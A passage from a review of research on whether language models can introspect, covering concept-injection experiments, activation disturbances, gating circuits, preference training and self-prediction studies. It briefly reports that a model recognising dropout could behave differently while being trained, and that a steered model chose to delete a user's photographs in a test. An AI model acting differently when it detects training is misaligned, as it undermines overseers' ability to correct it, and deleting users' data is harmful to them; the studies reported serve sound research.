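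Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens and found a clear "yes" at around layer 60 of the network's 64, which faded in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in Qwen3-235B and Llama when those models denied an injection. Testing only a model's answers can therefore miss a signal that is present in earlier layers.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected, then read its choice from the upper layers. They scored the choices by mutual information, the amount by which a choice reduces uncertainty about the true concept. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give

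log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits,

and random choices would give zero. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits. The model nearly always recognised "programming" and usually "death" and "truth", but never "cats" or "bread". This looks like better identification than Lederman and Mahowald found, but they object that traces of the injection could make the right label more probable without the model having recognised anything.

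### Finding which sentence researchers disturbed

Yes-or-no questions can give misleading results in small models. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and at first seemed to find that it detected them with 97.3% accuracy. They had counted a detection whenever the injection moved the model towards "yes", although on average it still favoured "no". But the same injections also moved it towards "yes" on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 on the question about injections and by 3.22 on the unrelated ones, so the apparent detection was entirely a general shift towards "yes". Lindsey had looked for such a shift in Opus 4.1 and not found it.

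Hahami and colleagues then used questions that the model couldn't answer correctly through such a shift alone. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which one it was. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected concepts into two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do this only for injections in the first several layers, and its accuracy fell to chance by about layer 10.

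A model might still pass these tests without monitoring anything, if a disturbed sentence stands out and the model picks it whatever the question. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tests this possibility with disturbances that have no meaning of their own and don't push the model towards a particular word. Dropout sets a random share of the numbers in a vector to zero and scales up the rest. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each number.

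The researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked eight open models which one had been disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight reached around 80% accuracy or better, and most reached 100%. At the same strengths, the models also answered easy questions about the sentences, such as which one was about animals, with at least 95% accuracy. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would have answered only half of those questions correctly.

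Most of the models could also detect a disturbance in a single sentence, with nothing to compare it to. When there was no disturbance, they reported one at most 12.6% of the time. At the top of the usable range, most reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9%. The disturbances didn't make them similarly inclined to say yes to other questions, such as whether an English sentence was in French.

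Two Qwen models could tell the kinds of disturbance apart to some extent, and more accurately as the disturbance grew stronger. When the options were "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B correctly chose "jitter" for noise 86.7% of the time. The pattern did not appear with any of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". According to the developers' technical documents, none of the models was trained with either disturbance. These two models seem to connect a word learned from text with a state they had never been in, and Fornasiere and colleagues cannot fully explain how. They also see a safety concern, because some developers use dropout only during training, and a model that recognised it could behave differently while being trained.

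### Planted states that models do not report

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the largest negative result, from eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave the models ordinary benchmark questions, changed one component at a time, such as an attention component or a point in the residual stream, and asked whether anything in their computation had changed. He compared their reports with those from unchanged runs, and used random changes to control for general disruption. As a further comparison, he tested what a reader could infer from the visible text alone.

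The reports were scored by the probability that a run with a change would get a higher "something changed" score than the matching run without one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. Yet a probe on the activations detected whether a change had been made with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but stated lower confidence in it after a real change. Scoring its stated confidence gave 0.647.

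These models are much smaller than Claude Opus or Qwen3-235B, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Fornasiere and colleagues got clear detections from models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed every layer across a whole sentence, while Ferrara changed one component. The prompt also matters. Hahami and colleagues' model found the right sentence among ten even though its yes-or-no answers were uninformative, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got a hundredfold increase by adding a document to the prompt. Ferrara's result is strong evidence that small models don't readily report such changes when asked, but weaker evidence that no question could get them to.

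In a later study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) planted a state with obvious consequences for behaviour. Other researchers had found a direction in the residual stream that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other bodily sensations. Ferrara added this vector to the activations of Llama and Qwen models while they carried out neutral tasks, then asked what had changed. The study did not test whether the models felt anything.

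The pain vector strongly affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector and 16% to 29% with a sadness vector. But when asked to report its state after the pain vector was injected, it did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials. The smaller models almost never named it either. A probe on the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy.

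"Pain" may not be the best word for what the vector represents to a model. When Ferrara had Llama complete the phrase "I feel:" with the vector active, it often wrote about guilt and worthlessness but never about physical pain. A model could therefore notice the state and still not choose "pain" from a list. But this can't explain every failure to report the state, because Qwen2.5-32B said every time that nothing had changed when it was run without an adapter that reduced its trained tendency to deny having feelings.

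He also kept the vector active while the models answered, in case they could report the state only while they were in it. At about the strength the original researchers used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8%, but it also named pain in 38.3% of cases when he asked about the tone of a neutral passage someone else had written. The vector was pushing everything Llama wrote towards pain, so the higher rate isn't evidence that Llama was reporting its own state.

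The results for sadness and fear were less uniform. At the higher strength, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and in 7.5% of its judgements of the neutral passage. So the failure to report pain doesn't extend to every emotion, although in most comparisons for sadness and fear the models named the emotion no more often in themselves than in the passage. After Ferrara trained small adapters to report the planted state, the models named it correctly on nearly every new task, so the information needed for a correct report was available.

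## What produces these detections, and do they amount to introspection?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B, an open 62-layer model from Google, turns an injected vector for a concept such as "garlic" into a report that it detects an injected thought. The study used a prompt from Lindsey, a co-author, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37. Gemma detected the average concept in 38.2% of trials, but it detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 concepts never. It always detected garlic and never detected silk or irony. With "irony" injected, it denied detecting anything but added that it felt "a bit like a character in a philosophical joke".

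Gemma produced no false positives in control trials numbered 1 to 10, but asking about "Trial 30" reliably led it to report detecting apples.

### Gates and evidence carriers

Macar and colleagues studied Gemma's MLPs with transcoders, which approximate an MLP's computation using many separate, more interpretable features. They measured how strongly each feature pushed Gemma towards "No" and away from "Yes" just before it answered, and called the top 200 features "gates". The gates tend to be most active when there is no injection. The activity of the leading gate, in layer 45, falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the concept vector. Gemma therefore answers "No" by default, and an injection has to suppress the gates for Gemma to answer "Yes".

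To test this, the researchers reset the gates in injected runs to their activity without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they did the reverse, copying the suppressed gate activity into runs without an injection, Gemma falsely reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore account for much, but not all, of the detection.

The gates are mostly in layers 45 to 61, some way after the injection. Features called evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection, connect the injection to the gates. A carrier becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in a particular direction, and it suppresses the gates. Some carriers are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and transitions in informal writing. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and resetting the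 top few reduced detection only slightly. Resetting all the carriers for a concept roughly doubled the leading gate's activity. Because so many carriers act on the same gates, the network can detect a concept without a dedicated detector.

Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the network. To test naming separately, Macar and colleagues began Gemma's reply by stating that it had detected a thought, then let it name the concept. Resetting the gates lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best with injections in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as the injections moved to later layers. The researchers don't find the naming surprising, since adding a "bread" vector near the output should make a model write "bread".

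Lederman and Mahowald found a similar separation in Qwen3-235B when they replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the injected concept, such as "Bread". The replacement raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.

### The role of preference training

Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues looked for the stage of training that changes this in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published a copy of the model from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, OLMo still raised many false alarms. They fell to about zero only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, DPO minimises

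loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]).

Here p is the probability that the model gives a reply, p₀ is that probability before this training, β is a scaling constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The researchers then ran their own versions of this stage, starting from the supervised model and using 5,000 pairs. They scored each version by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate:

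| Further training | Detection minus false alarms, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected replies swapped at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the preferred replies only | −13.5 |

Training on the preferred replies alone didn't help, so the improvement depends on the contrast between good and bad replies. The subject of the replies mattered much less. Training only on multilingual pairs gave a gain of 14.9 points, and training only on mathematics pairs gave 7.8, though neither subject has any obvious connection with injected thoughts.

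Macar and colleagues don't know why the contrast has this effect. The leading gate's response to injections is much weaker in Gemma before post-training, which suggests that post-training builds the gating mechanism rather than bringing out an existing one. But DPO can't be the whole explanation for Gemma, because when the researchers applied it to the pre-trained model, they reached at most +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished version.

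### An ability that ordinary prompts leave unused

Post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which could suppress correct reports. Macar and colleagues tested this by removing from Gemma's activations the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. At a lower injection strength than in the main test, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained five models to prefer replies that claimed some functional counterpart to human inner states. Detection rose in all five at the same injection strength, and false alarms stayed near zero, but training the models to sound emotional greatly increased false alarms.

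The researchers got the largest improvement by training a single bias vector and adding it to the output of one of Gemma's MLPs in every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts, with the correct answer as the target, and tested it on 100 others. With the vector at layer 29, the detection rate rose by 74.7 points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose by 54.7 points, with no false alarms.

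The vector is the same in every trial, so it can't indicate whether an injection has occurred. The rest of the network, whose weights did not change, must supply that information. The vector also helped when the injection came at a later layer, where the vector could not have acted on it directly. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly makes Gemma more likely to report what its existing mechanisms detect. The vector may also change those mechanisms somewhat, since the gates contributed less and features in late layers contributed more when it was present. Even so, a low detection rate with an ordinary prompt is weak evidence that a model can't detect injections.

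### A general push towards "yes"

If a model is almost certain to answer "No", nearly anything that disrupts its computation may make "Yes" more likely. Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, argued that this explains the apparent detections in small models. In Mistral 22B, injections affected answers to a control question in much the same way as answers to the question about injected thoughts, across the layers and strengths he tested. He found the same in smaller Qwen and Llama models. Hahami and colleagues found that the shift towards "yes" in Llama 3.1 8B was equally large on unrelated questions, which supports Godet's explanation.

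Macar and colleagues reply that no single "yes" direction can explain Gemma's detections. They subtracted one concept vector from another, then injected the difference and its opposite separately. If detection depended on one direction, at most one of the two could trigger it. But both did in 23.3% of pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected, and in 3.2% of pairs that it rarely detected. Resetting the 200 features that most promoted "Yes" made no meaningful difference to detection.

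One direction did affect detection, however, which was the average difference between the vectors for often and rarely detected concepts. When the researchers gave often-detected concepts the values that rarely detected ones have along this direction, the detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. A simple push along this direction could therefore account for part of the effect.

The test with opposite vectors doesn't rule out Godet's explanation, because a disruption in any direction could weaken a confident "No". Control questions give better evidence against it. Injection did not make Claude say yes more often to Lindsey's unrelated questions, and at some layers Qwen3-235B reported injections more often than it agreed with any of Lederman and Mahowald's odd claims. Models can also pick out a disturbed sentence from a list, which a push towards "yes" can't explain. Godet's account fits many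 results from small models and probably part of the effect in larger ones, but it doesn't explain all the detections.

### Saying the word without noticing it

The injected vector may also directly make the model more likely to say the matching word, as Lederman and Mahowald suspected. *Introspection or entropy?* calls this concept leakage. Once an injection has pushed a model into answering "yes", the model has to say what the thought is about, and an active "bread" vector makes "bread" a likely answer. The complete reply looks like successful introspection, even though neither step required introspection.

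As Anthropic points out, Claude reports the injection before it names the concept. Macar and colleagues also tried a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. Their models still reported injections at moderate rates without false alarms, so the reports weren't just a way to bring up the injected concept.

Theia Vogel, a co-author of *Latent Introspection*, replies that her team switched the injection off before the model answered, so the vector could not supply the word directly. Lederman and Mahowald's objection is that stored traces of the vector could still supply it. The leakage explanation therefore seriously weakens naming as evidence of introspection, but weakens detection much less.

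### Causal bypassing

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, raise a more general problem. An intervention can produce an accurate self-report that doesn't depend on the state it describes, which they call "causal bypassing". Suppose researchers train a model to take risks and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The model may have detected its new tendency, or the training may have taught it the tendency and the description separately, in which case the description is true but doesn't depend on the tendency.

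They knew of only one experiment, concept injection, that effectively ruled this out. A vector for "bread" is connected with bread, not with the idea of altered activations, so it shouldn't lead directly to a report of an injection. The discussion under their post is more cautious, because steering is a blunt and poorly understood tool that could produce a "yes" in some subtler way. It includes a proposed stricter test in which the question names a concept other than the injected one. A model that was making up its answer should then tend to answer "no".

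Causal bypassing occurs in practice. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to report the activation of a single neuron. Its reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers changed the neuron's activation while the model ran, reports on neurons in late layers mostly did not reflect the change. The model had evidently learned to estimate the usual activation from other information.

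Tang and colleagues test models on both naturally occurring values of an internal state and values the researchers have set. A model that succeeds only on the natural values is answering without using that state. If it succeeds only on the altered values, it may be detecting an anomaly without being able to read the state in normal operation. Concept injection tests only altered states, so a model could pass by detecting anomalies.

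### Telling an injection from a manipulated prompt

Singh and colleagues designed an experiment around this possibility. In both the injection and the control trials of Lindsey's test, the statements "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are either both true or both false, so a model that can detect only the second will still answer correctly. The researchers added a third kind of trial in which only the second statement is true:

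| Trial | "My activations were altered" | "Something is unusual" |
|---|---|---|
| Control | False | False |
| Injection | True | True |
| Manipulated prompt | False | True |

In the new "gaslight" trials, the researchers added a passage before the usual explanation, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept such as olives and had to relate everything to it. They did not alter the model's activations. They used 32 concepts and tested each model at the injection layer and strength where it was most accurate.

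When limited to Lindsey's two answers, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected some injections and raised few false alarms, but they also labelled manipulated prompts as injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5% of trials with a manipulated prompt, but only 10.9% of trials with a real injection and no control trials.

The researchers then told the models about all three kinds of trial and asked which kind each one was. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers:

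| Actual trial | Answered "control" | Answered "injection" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama usually detected that something had happened in injection trials, but it attributed this to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. With different wording, it performed near chance and answered "injection" too often. Qwen3-32B mostly answered "control" regardless of the trial. No model that reproduced Lindsey's result reliably distinguished the two kinds of intervention.

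Llama's answers do contain a little information about the kind of intervention. When it reported an intervention, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% after a manipulated prompt, although the rates varied widely between concepts. It also called 55% of the manipulated prompts normal, even though it could have identified them by reading the instructions to obsess over a concept. The failure may therefore partly reflect difficulty with the question. Gemma's result might also change in a better set-up, since Macar and colleagues got far more detections from the same model.

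Models also do not report an injection after every oddity in the text. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" with an unexplained "Bread", neither of their models reported an injection in control trials.

Singh and colleagues concede that their results do not show that models lack introspection. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell the two interventions apart. Passing their test would still not be enough to meet their second-order requirement, because the model might have learned some telltale sign of an injection. Conversely, a model could monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from. They also note that Lindsey defines introspection by what a model can do, and they do not accuse him of claiming the stronger kind. They conclude that success in the two-way test is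 not enough to establish that a model monitors its own states.

### Later studies of the mechanism

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue against the explanation that models detect anomalies in general. They gave three smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families a list of ten labelled words and injected a concept vector at one word or none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Averaged over six sets of labels, the models chose the right word in 44% to 66% of injection trials.

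The researchers traced these answers to two groups of attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention module. Gate heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two router heads in a later layer influence which position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their activity without an injection, the model answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the position. When the two groups received signals from injections at different words, the model reported the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

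Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma, but Zou and colleagues used a different task, in which models had to carry information from one of ten positions to the answer. Both studies found that a model can have information about the injection and still not report it, because a separate mechanism can hold the answer at "no" or "none". Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, because the model doesn't translate the injected state directly into an answer.

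The researchers also injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. The models reported a position about as often as they did with no injection, or less often, which suggests that a large disturbance is not enough to produce a detection. But the comparison favours the concept vectors, because the researchers had searched the models' English vocabulary for the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately and had not selected the random vectors this way.

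Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) did find, in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, that a model could locate random vectors better than chance. They injected a vector while the pre-trained OLMo 3 32B processed one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence was affected. With injections at layer 6, the model was right in 42.8% of trials with concept vectors and 32.6% with random ones, compared with 11.1% for guessing. At layer 0, it averaged 89.6% across both kinds.

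Rubin and colleagues' model could do this before post-training, but Macar and colleagues' pre-trained models could not tell injection trials from control trials. The difference may come from the tasks, because Rubin and colleagues' model always had to choose a sentence and never had to decide whether there had been an injection. Pre-training may be enough for a model to locate a disturbance, while preference training may be needed to stop it from reporting one that isn't there. Rubin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

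Rubin and colleagues' main result is that the task may require little. After 8.4 billion tokens of pre-training, a small fraction of the full amount, a probe could identify the disturbed sentence from the model's activations with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Even in untrained networks with random weights, a probe found the sentence 31.5% of the time after a very strong injection, compared with 11.5% without one. The architecture alone can therefore carry a readable trace of the disturbance to later positions. They do not think this rules out introspection, but they point out that a model could learn to report such a trace without access to the rest of its computation.

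Another kind of self-report may depend on a different mechanism. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to predict which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. At layer 60, the model's attention was spread over more of the text when it made this prediction than when it simply answered. They call this attention diffusion. Copying the wider attention pattern into the run where it simply answered reproduced 23.9% of the shift in its preference between the two options. But the two runs used different prompts, so the wider attention may come from the prompt's wording rather than any self-examination.

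Zou and colleagues accept that their models may be detecting anomalies and consider this compatible with introspection if the report depends on an internal change and isn't a direct translation of it. Singh and colleagues require evidence that the model represents the change as something about its own processing. The circuits found so far don't settle this disagreement, because a network could use such gates for self-monitoring or as a simple alarm.

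For a model that needs to check its reasoning, it matters more whether these circuits respond to ordinary errors. Zou and colleagues injected vectors three to six times as long as the activations they disturbed, and Rubin and colleagues' main test used vectors four times as long as a typical activation. When a model guesses a digit in a multiplication, nobody has injected a vector, and the guess may look like any other step. Macar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanisms they found play any part in other kinds of introspection.

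## Can a model report what drives its ordinary behaviour?

When a model chooses a flat or finishes a sentence, researchers haven't planted a state in it, so they need another way to establish the correct self-report. Some run the model and record what it does, others measure its activations, and others train a known preference into it and ask about that preference later. In each case, it is hard to show that the model didn't work out its answer from the question, as an outsider could.

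### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own answers to prompts. For example, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". If the researchers asked it in a separate conversation for the second character of its response, the correct answer would be "u". They also asked whether the model would continue a sequence with an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning.

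Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

GPT-4o could have improved just by learning patterns in the examples, so Binder and colleagues also trained models on each other's behaviour. GPT-4o then predicted Llama 3.1 70B's answers with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted its own with 48.5%. Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so extra data didn't close the gap. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only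 0.8 points when predicting itself.

Self-prediction training also made the models much better at predicting the probabilities of different answers, even though the training examples recorded only each model's most likely answer. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time. On the animal task, self-prediction training cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3.

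In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, using 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour but no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

### Simulating the answer

Binder and colleagues suggest a simple mechanism for these results, which they call self-simulation. The network's middle layers compute the answer it would give, "Fuji", and later layers pick out the second letter. This would explain why predictions follow a change in behaviour without further training, since the same computation produces both. It would also explain some of the failures, since a single pass has too few layers to simulate a whole film review. The models could not predict the sentiment of a review they would write,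 the name of a story's main character or the length of a response.

Self-simulation gives a model privileged access, because another model can't run the same computation. But Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation doesn't require the model to represent anything about its own processing. The later layers process "Fuji" as they would a word in the prompt. Binder and colleagues define introspection as the ability to report things that a stronger model with the same training data can't, whatever the mechanism.

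Simulation also has limited use for checking an answer. If a model is inclined to say that 91 is a prime number, simulating its answer will produce the same "yes" without revealing that it is wrong. To predict whether its answer will be right, the model needs information about the world as well as about its own output. The researchers also acknowledge that their tasks have no practical application, because anyone who wants to know what a model will do can run it.

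They also asked a more practical question, whether a model would change its answer when a user replied "Are you sure?" This matters to anyone who relies on the model to check its work. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Llama had no advantage in predicting itself, perhaps because some questions make any model likely to change its answer.

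### Judgements about language

A model might predict its own behaviour better than another model does simply because the two models are too different. Models trained on different text will each have patterns of behaviour that are hard for the other to learn, even from thousands of examples. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore included very similar models in its comparison, such as versions of the open model OLMo-2 that differ only in the random numbers from which training started. The study tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning any of them for the task.

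Language suits this test because researchers can measure a model's preference between two sentences directly. For a pair such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", the direct preference is

Δdirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, and used the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2" to calculate a stated preference:

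Δstated = log P("1") − log P("2").

They averaged this over both orders of the sentences. If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its stated preferences should track its own direct preferences more closely than they track those of a very similar model.

The models judged grammar well by either method, so they evidently understood the questions. But on the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones did, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself.

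A model can judge English grammar without consulting its own probabilities, so this test may not have required introspection. The researchers' other experiment partly addresses that objection. They asked models to choose between two continuations of a text. Some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, so neither continuation was correct. For those texts, a model had little basis for choosing except its own inclination, but the result was the same.

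The question still asked which continuation was better, not which one the model would produce. Binder and colleagues asked explicitly about the model's own behaviour, and their models did poorly until they were trained on thousands of examples. The two studies are compatible if models don't consult their own dispositions by default but can learn to do so on simple tasks. Song, Mahowald and Hu instead suspect that Binder and colleagues' result partly reflects differences between the models. The experiment with Claude's answers makes that less likely, because the old and new versions of GPT-4o were closely related and the predictions still matched the new version better.

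### Sampling temperature

Researchers disagree about whether a model introspects when it infers its own sampling temperature, a setting that no layer of the network contains. Comșa and Shanahan count the inference as introspection. They chose temperature because people have nothing like it, so a model can't answer by imitating human accounts of introspection. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. After they told it that it had one, it gave the right answer at a low setting and failed at a high one.

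In a separate paper on temperature, Song and colleagues reject this because an outside reader could infer the same thing from the text. The subject of a sentence can also mislead the model. Three of their four models reported a high temperature more often after a sentence about unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures) than after one about elephants.

In principle, a model could judge its own temperature better than an outside reader could. Its activations at each position favour some next tokens over others, and later layers could detect that the sampling software kept picking unlikely ones. But the models had no such advantage, so they don't seem to use any signal of this kind, at least when asked in this way.

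### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Other researchers measure a state inside the model and test whether the model can report the measurement. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a reading of their own brain activity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that describe moral or immoral acts, recorded its activations at one layer and averaged them over each sentence. They then chose a direction w in the activations and gave each sentence a label:

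label = 1 if w · h > c, and 0 otherwise,

where h is the averaged activation and c is a cut-off. The model saw a series of sentences with their labels and had to supply the label for a new one. The prompt did not explain what the labels meant.

One of the directions came from a probe that separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Accuracy rose as the model saw more examples. It was highest for the moral direction, and higher for components that account for more of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity, and call this part a "metacognitive space".

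However, the label may be obvious from the sentence. If a direction separates moral from immoral acts, a model can label "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" by judging the act, without consulting the activations from which the researchers computed the label. Ji-An and colleagues do not claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Aoki and colleagues object that the design doesn't ensure privileged access.

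In one of two tests of the objection, Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The resulting direction in the model's activations had no connection with morality, but a model that could read those activations could in principle still have predicted the labels perfectly. Accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label.

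For the principal components, they trained classifiers on the token vectors that enter the network before the first layer. These classifiers had no access to anything the network computed, but matched or exceeded the model's own accuracy. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

The classifiers show that a model can do well on this task without introspecting. The shuffled labels are weaker evidence that it can't introspect, because an arbitrary direction may be one of the hardest things to report. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude could most easily report concepts with short names, and a direction built from shuffled labels has no name.

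### Competing answers

A more elaborate version of the experiment tests models when what they have learned conflicts with what a prompt asserts. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as who manufactured the Infiniti QX, after stating that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, it was Fiat rather than Nissan, the correct answer. While the model reasoned, the researchers measured how strongly its activations represented each answer.

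To do this, they copied a state from the residual stream into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Nissan, the state scored 1 for Nissan, and otherwise 0. The strength of an answer b is the average of these scores over all the layers and positions they examined:

strength(b) = (1 / number of states) × Σ score(state, b).

This measure has some causal support. When the researchers amplified a state that represented the answer a model had not chosen, the model's final preference moved towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and task.

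They then asked whether models could report these strengths. Each model was given 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 for low, middle or high strength. It wasn't told what the labels meant, and had to label new questions. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. On factual questions, Llama 70B was right 46% to 54% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 42% to 48%. On a second task, working out which noun a pronoun refers to, Gemma scored 39% to 43% and Llama was barely above chance.

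Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a state that represented the false answer while leaving the question unchanged. Gemma's share of "high" labels for that answer rose from 17% to 47% on the factual questions. They argue that a model relying on patterns in the text would not have changed its labels.

Singh and colleagues repeated their test on the factual questions, but gave the classifiers only the initial vectors for the names of the question's subject and the false answer. These vectors did not indicate that the prompt contained a false statement or a source for it.

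| Strength to predict | Model | Model's own accuracy | Classifier that sees two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Llama 70B | 46% | 50% |
| False answer | Llama 70B | 54% | 55% |
| Correct answer | Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 57% |
| False answer | Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 50% |

They suspect that the classifiers picked up something as simple as how common a name is. A model's knowledge of a place is harder to override if the place came up often in its training data. The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifiers were trained on examples drawn from half of the 900 questions, while the models saw only 30. But it shows that the names contain much of the information.

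The injection result doesn't answer the question either. If a model estimates the strength of an answer from the names in the question, injecting a state for one of those names will change the estimate. The result shows that the model's labels depend on internal states, which is true of everything a model writes.

### Reporting a preference learned from examples

A better test would use a fact about the model that the question doesn't reveal. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such facts by training random preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They made up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Every choice involved five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight from −100 to +100. The decision-maker always took the option with the higher score:

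score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where each w is a weight and each x is the value of an attribute on a common scale.

Suppose there are just three attributes, and Macbeth gives natural light a weight of +80, quiet +10 and ceiling height −60. Flat A scores 0.9 for light, 0.2 for quiet and 0.8 for ceiling height. Flat B scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1.

A: 80 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2 − 60 × 0.8 = 26

B: 80 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.6 − 60 × 0.1 = 40

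Macbeth takes flat B, which is darker but has the low ceilings he likes. The training examples contained only the two options and the choice, not the weights, and common sense wouldn't suggest that someone prefers low ceilings.

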